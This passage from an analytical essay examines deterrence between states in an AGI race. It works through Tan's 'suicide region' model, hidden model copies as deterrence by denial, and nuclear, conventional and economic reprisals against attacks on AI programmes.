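A state that considers disabling a rival's AI programme probably fears how the rival will use it, and so may expect to lose a great deal by waiting.

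Suppose the attacker expects to lose 30 if it does nothing, and would lose 25 from a reprisal if it attacks. If an attack would remove the danger completely, even a guaranteed reprisal would not deter it. But if the rival could use surviving weights and staff to rebuild, the attack might reduce the expected loss only from 30 to 20. The attacker would then gain 10, before counting any reprisal, so a 40 per cent chance of reprisal would deter it.

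A 4 per cent chance would still be far too small. But the example shows that hidden copies can discourage an attack by making it less useful, even if the state never uses them to retaliate. This is deterrence by denial, and it does not require the rival to believe that anyone would order a reprisal. Copies may be better suited to this than to punishing an attacker.

The same copies could make war more likely if they frighten the attacker more than they discourage it. A state with access to its rival's power grid could strike first instead of waiting to retaliate, and it might be tempted to do so before the rival repaired the flaws that allowed access. Many of the Chinese authors CNA surveyed worry about this kind of first-mover advantage in cyberspace and in space.

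### The "Suicide Region" model

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) assumes that the victim of an attack cannot hit back, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it might be able to. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and the prize is worth V. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe in which each state loses D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the prize.

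Deploying first is worth

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and coming second is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it does not affect which is better. A state therefore prefers to deploy first when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan argues that S is close to zero because the winner would dominate its rival in every field. If π is 0.9, I is 1 and D is 100, a state prefers to deploy first once the prize exceeds 1.1, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 12.2. The range between these figures is the "suicide region", in which each state races despite expecting a net loss.

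Tan derives the threshold given earlier for a nuclear first strike, (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds and D is the damage from retaliation. With the same numbers, the threshold is 12.2, and it rises as retaliation becomes more destructive. Tan concludes that mutual assured destruction does not work in an AGI race because nobody can threaten a second strike.

But much of the contrast comes from what Tan assumes about waiting. His nuclear leader is safe if he waits, whereas his AGI leader faces the same chance of catastrophe whether he waits or deploys, because his rival will deploy if he doesn't. If the nuclear leader also expected his rival to attack, the size of the disaster would matter much less to his decision, as the earlier calculations with very large losses showed. And if the AGI leader could trust his rival to wait, the risk of catastrophe would be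 a reason not to deploy.

Tan partly accepts this. He thinks reliable monitoring could calm the race while the rival is clearly far from AGI. But he expects a dangerous rush near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system of its own.

If we relax the assumption that there is no second strike, the state that comes second might keep some of the prize, perhaps because it has copied the winner's AI model, or it might be able to punish the winner. Tan's model includes only the first possibility, so the last three rows of the table extend the model by adding the expected damage from a reprisal to the disadvantages of deploying first.

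| What happens to the state that comes second | Prize above which a state prefers to deploy first |
|---|---|
| It gets nothing and cannot retaliate | 1.1 |
| It keeps 25% of the prize | 2.2 |
| It keeps 45% of the prize | 11.1 |
| It has a 4% chance of a reprisal costing 25 | 2.2 |
| It has a 4% chance of a reprisal costing 100 | 5.6 |
| It has an 18% chance of a reprisal costing 100 | 21.1 |

With these numbers, sharing the prize removes the suicide region only if the second state keeps at least 48 per cent. A few surviving copies of an old model are unlikely to give it a share that large.

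The threat of reprisal also makes a state more reluctant to deploy, but it does not remove the suicide region. With a 4 per cent chance of a reprisal that causes a loss of 100, the lower limit rises from 1.1 to 5.6 and the upper limit from 12.2 to 16.7. The region stays the same width because a reprisal would punish the winner without making it take account of the catastrophe both states would share. Tan proposes making the first state deposit money it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. This works similarly, because only the state that deploys first has to pay.

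Tan's assumption is most plausible after the winner has had time to turn its AI into military power. On the day the winner deploys the AI, its rival would probably still have missiles, submarines and access to foreign networks. The rival's main difficulty would be deciding to use them before it knew how much it had lost.

### Reprisal by other means

A state that is behind in AI can retaliate with other weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think it could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible second strike. If a nuclear reprisal would do 1,000 units of damage and an AI reprisal 25, a 1 per cent chance of the nuclear reprisal means an expected damage of 10, ten times that of a 4 per cent chance of the AI reprisal. So even a slight chance that an attack on AI would lead to nuclear war may deter an attacker more than the chance of an AI reprisal does.

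Few people would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a data centre. The threat becomes more believable if the government thinks that losing its AI programme would leave it defenceless, but the attacker may not know the government thinks this.

A conventional reprisal would be more proportionate. The state could answer a strike on its data centres by hitting the attacker's, as Ukraine did in October 2026 after Russian attacks on Ukrainian ones. This would not require a secret software flaw, and the attacker could easily see that the weapons existed. A state that is behind in AI may have an advantage in such an exchange, since the leader probably has more data centres to lose. But the American mainland would be much harder for China to reach with conventional weapons than Russian cities were for Ukraine.

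Even proposals for protecting the leading country's AI do not rely on AI for retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to specific responses if anyone steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Its examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. The government would keep a detailed plan largely secret and publish a shorter, deliberately less specific statement. Sanctions might discourage theft, but they would not deter a rival that feared for its survival.

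States may well combine these threats. CNA's survey found that Chinese authors regard nuclear weapons as the core of a wider system of deterrence that includes advanced conventional weapons, cyberattacks and space weapons. Where they fear American technology is weakening China's ability to retaliate, they suggest building more warheads, adding ways to deliver them, and improving missile defences and space and cyber capabilities.

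*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly considers it safer for the United States to have a wide variety of ways to retaliate than to improve its existing ones. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, which may be too slow if AI speeds up the search for their weaknesses. A hidden AI could be one of these ways to retaliate. Even if it had only a small chance of working by itself, the attacker would have to find and disable it along with the others.

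This variety also makes a crisis harder to control. Some of the Chinese authors worry that when states can answer one kind of attack with a different kind, it may be hard to tell a first strike from retaliation.
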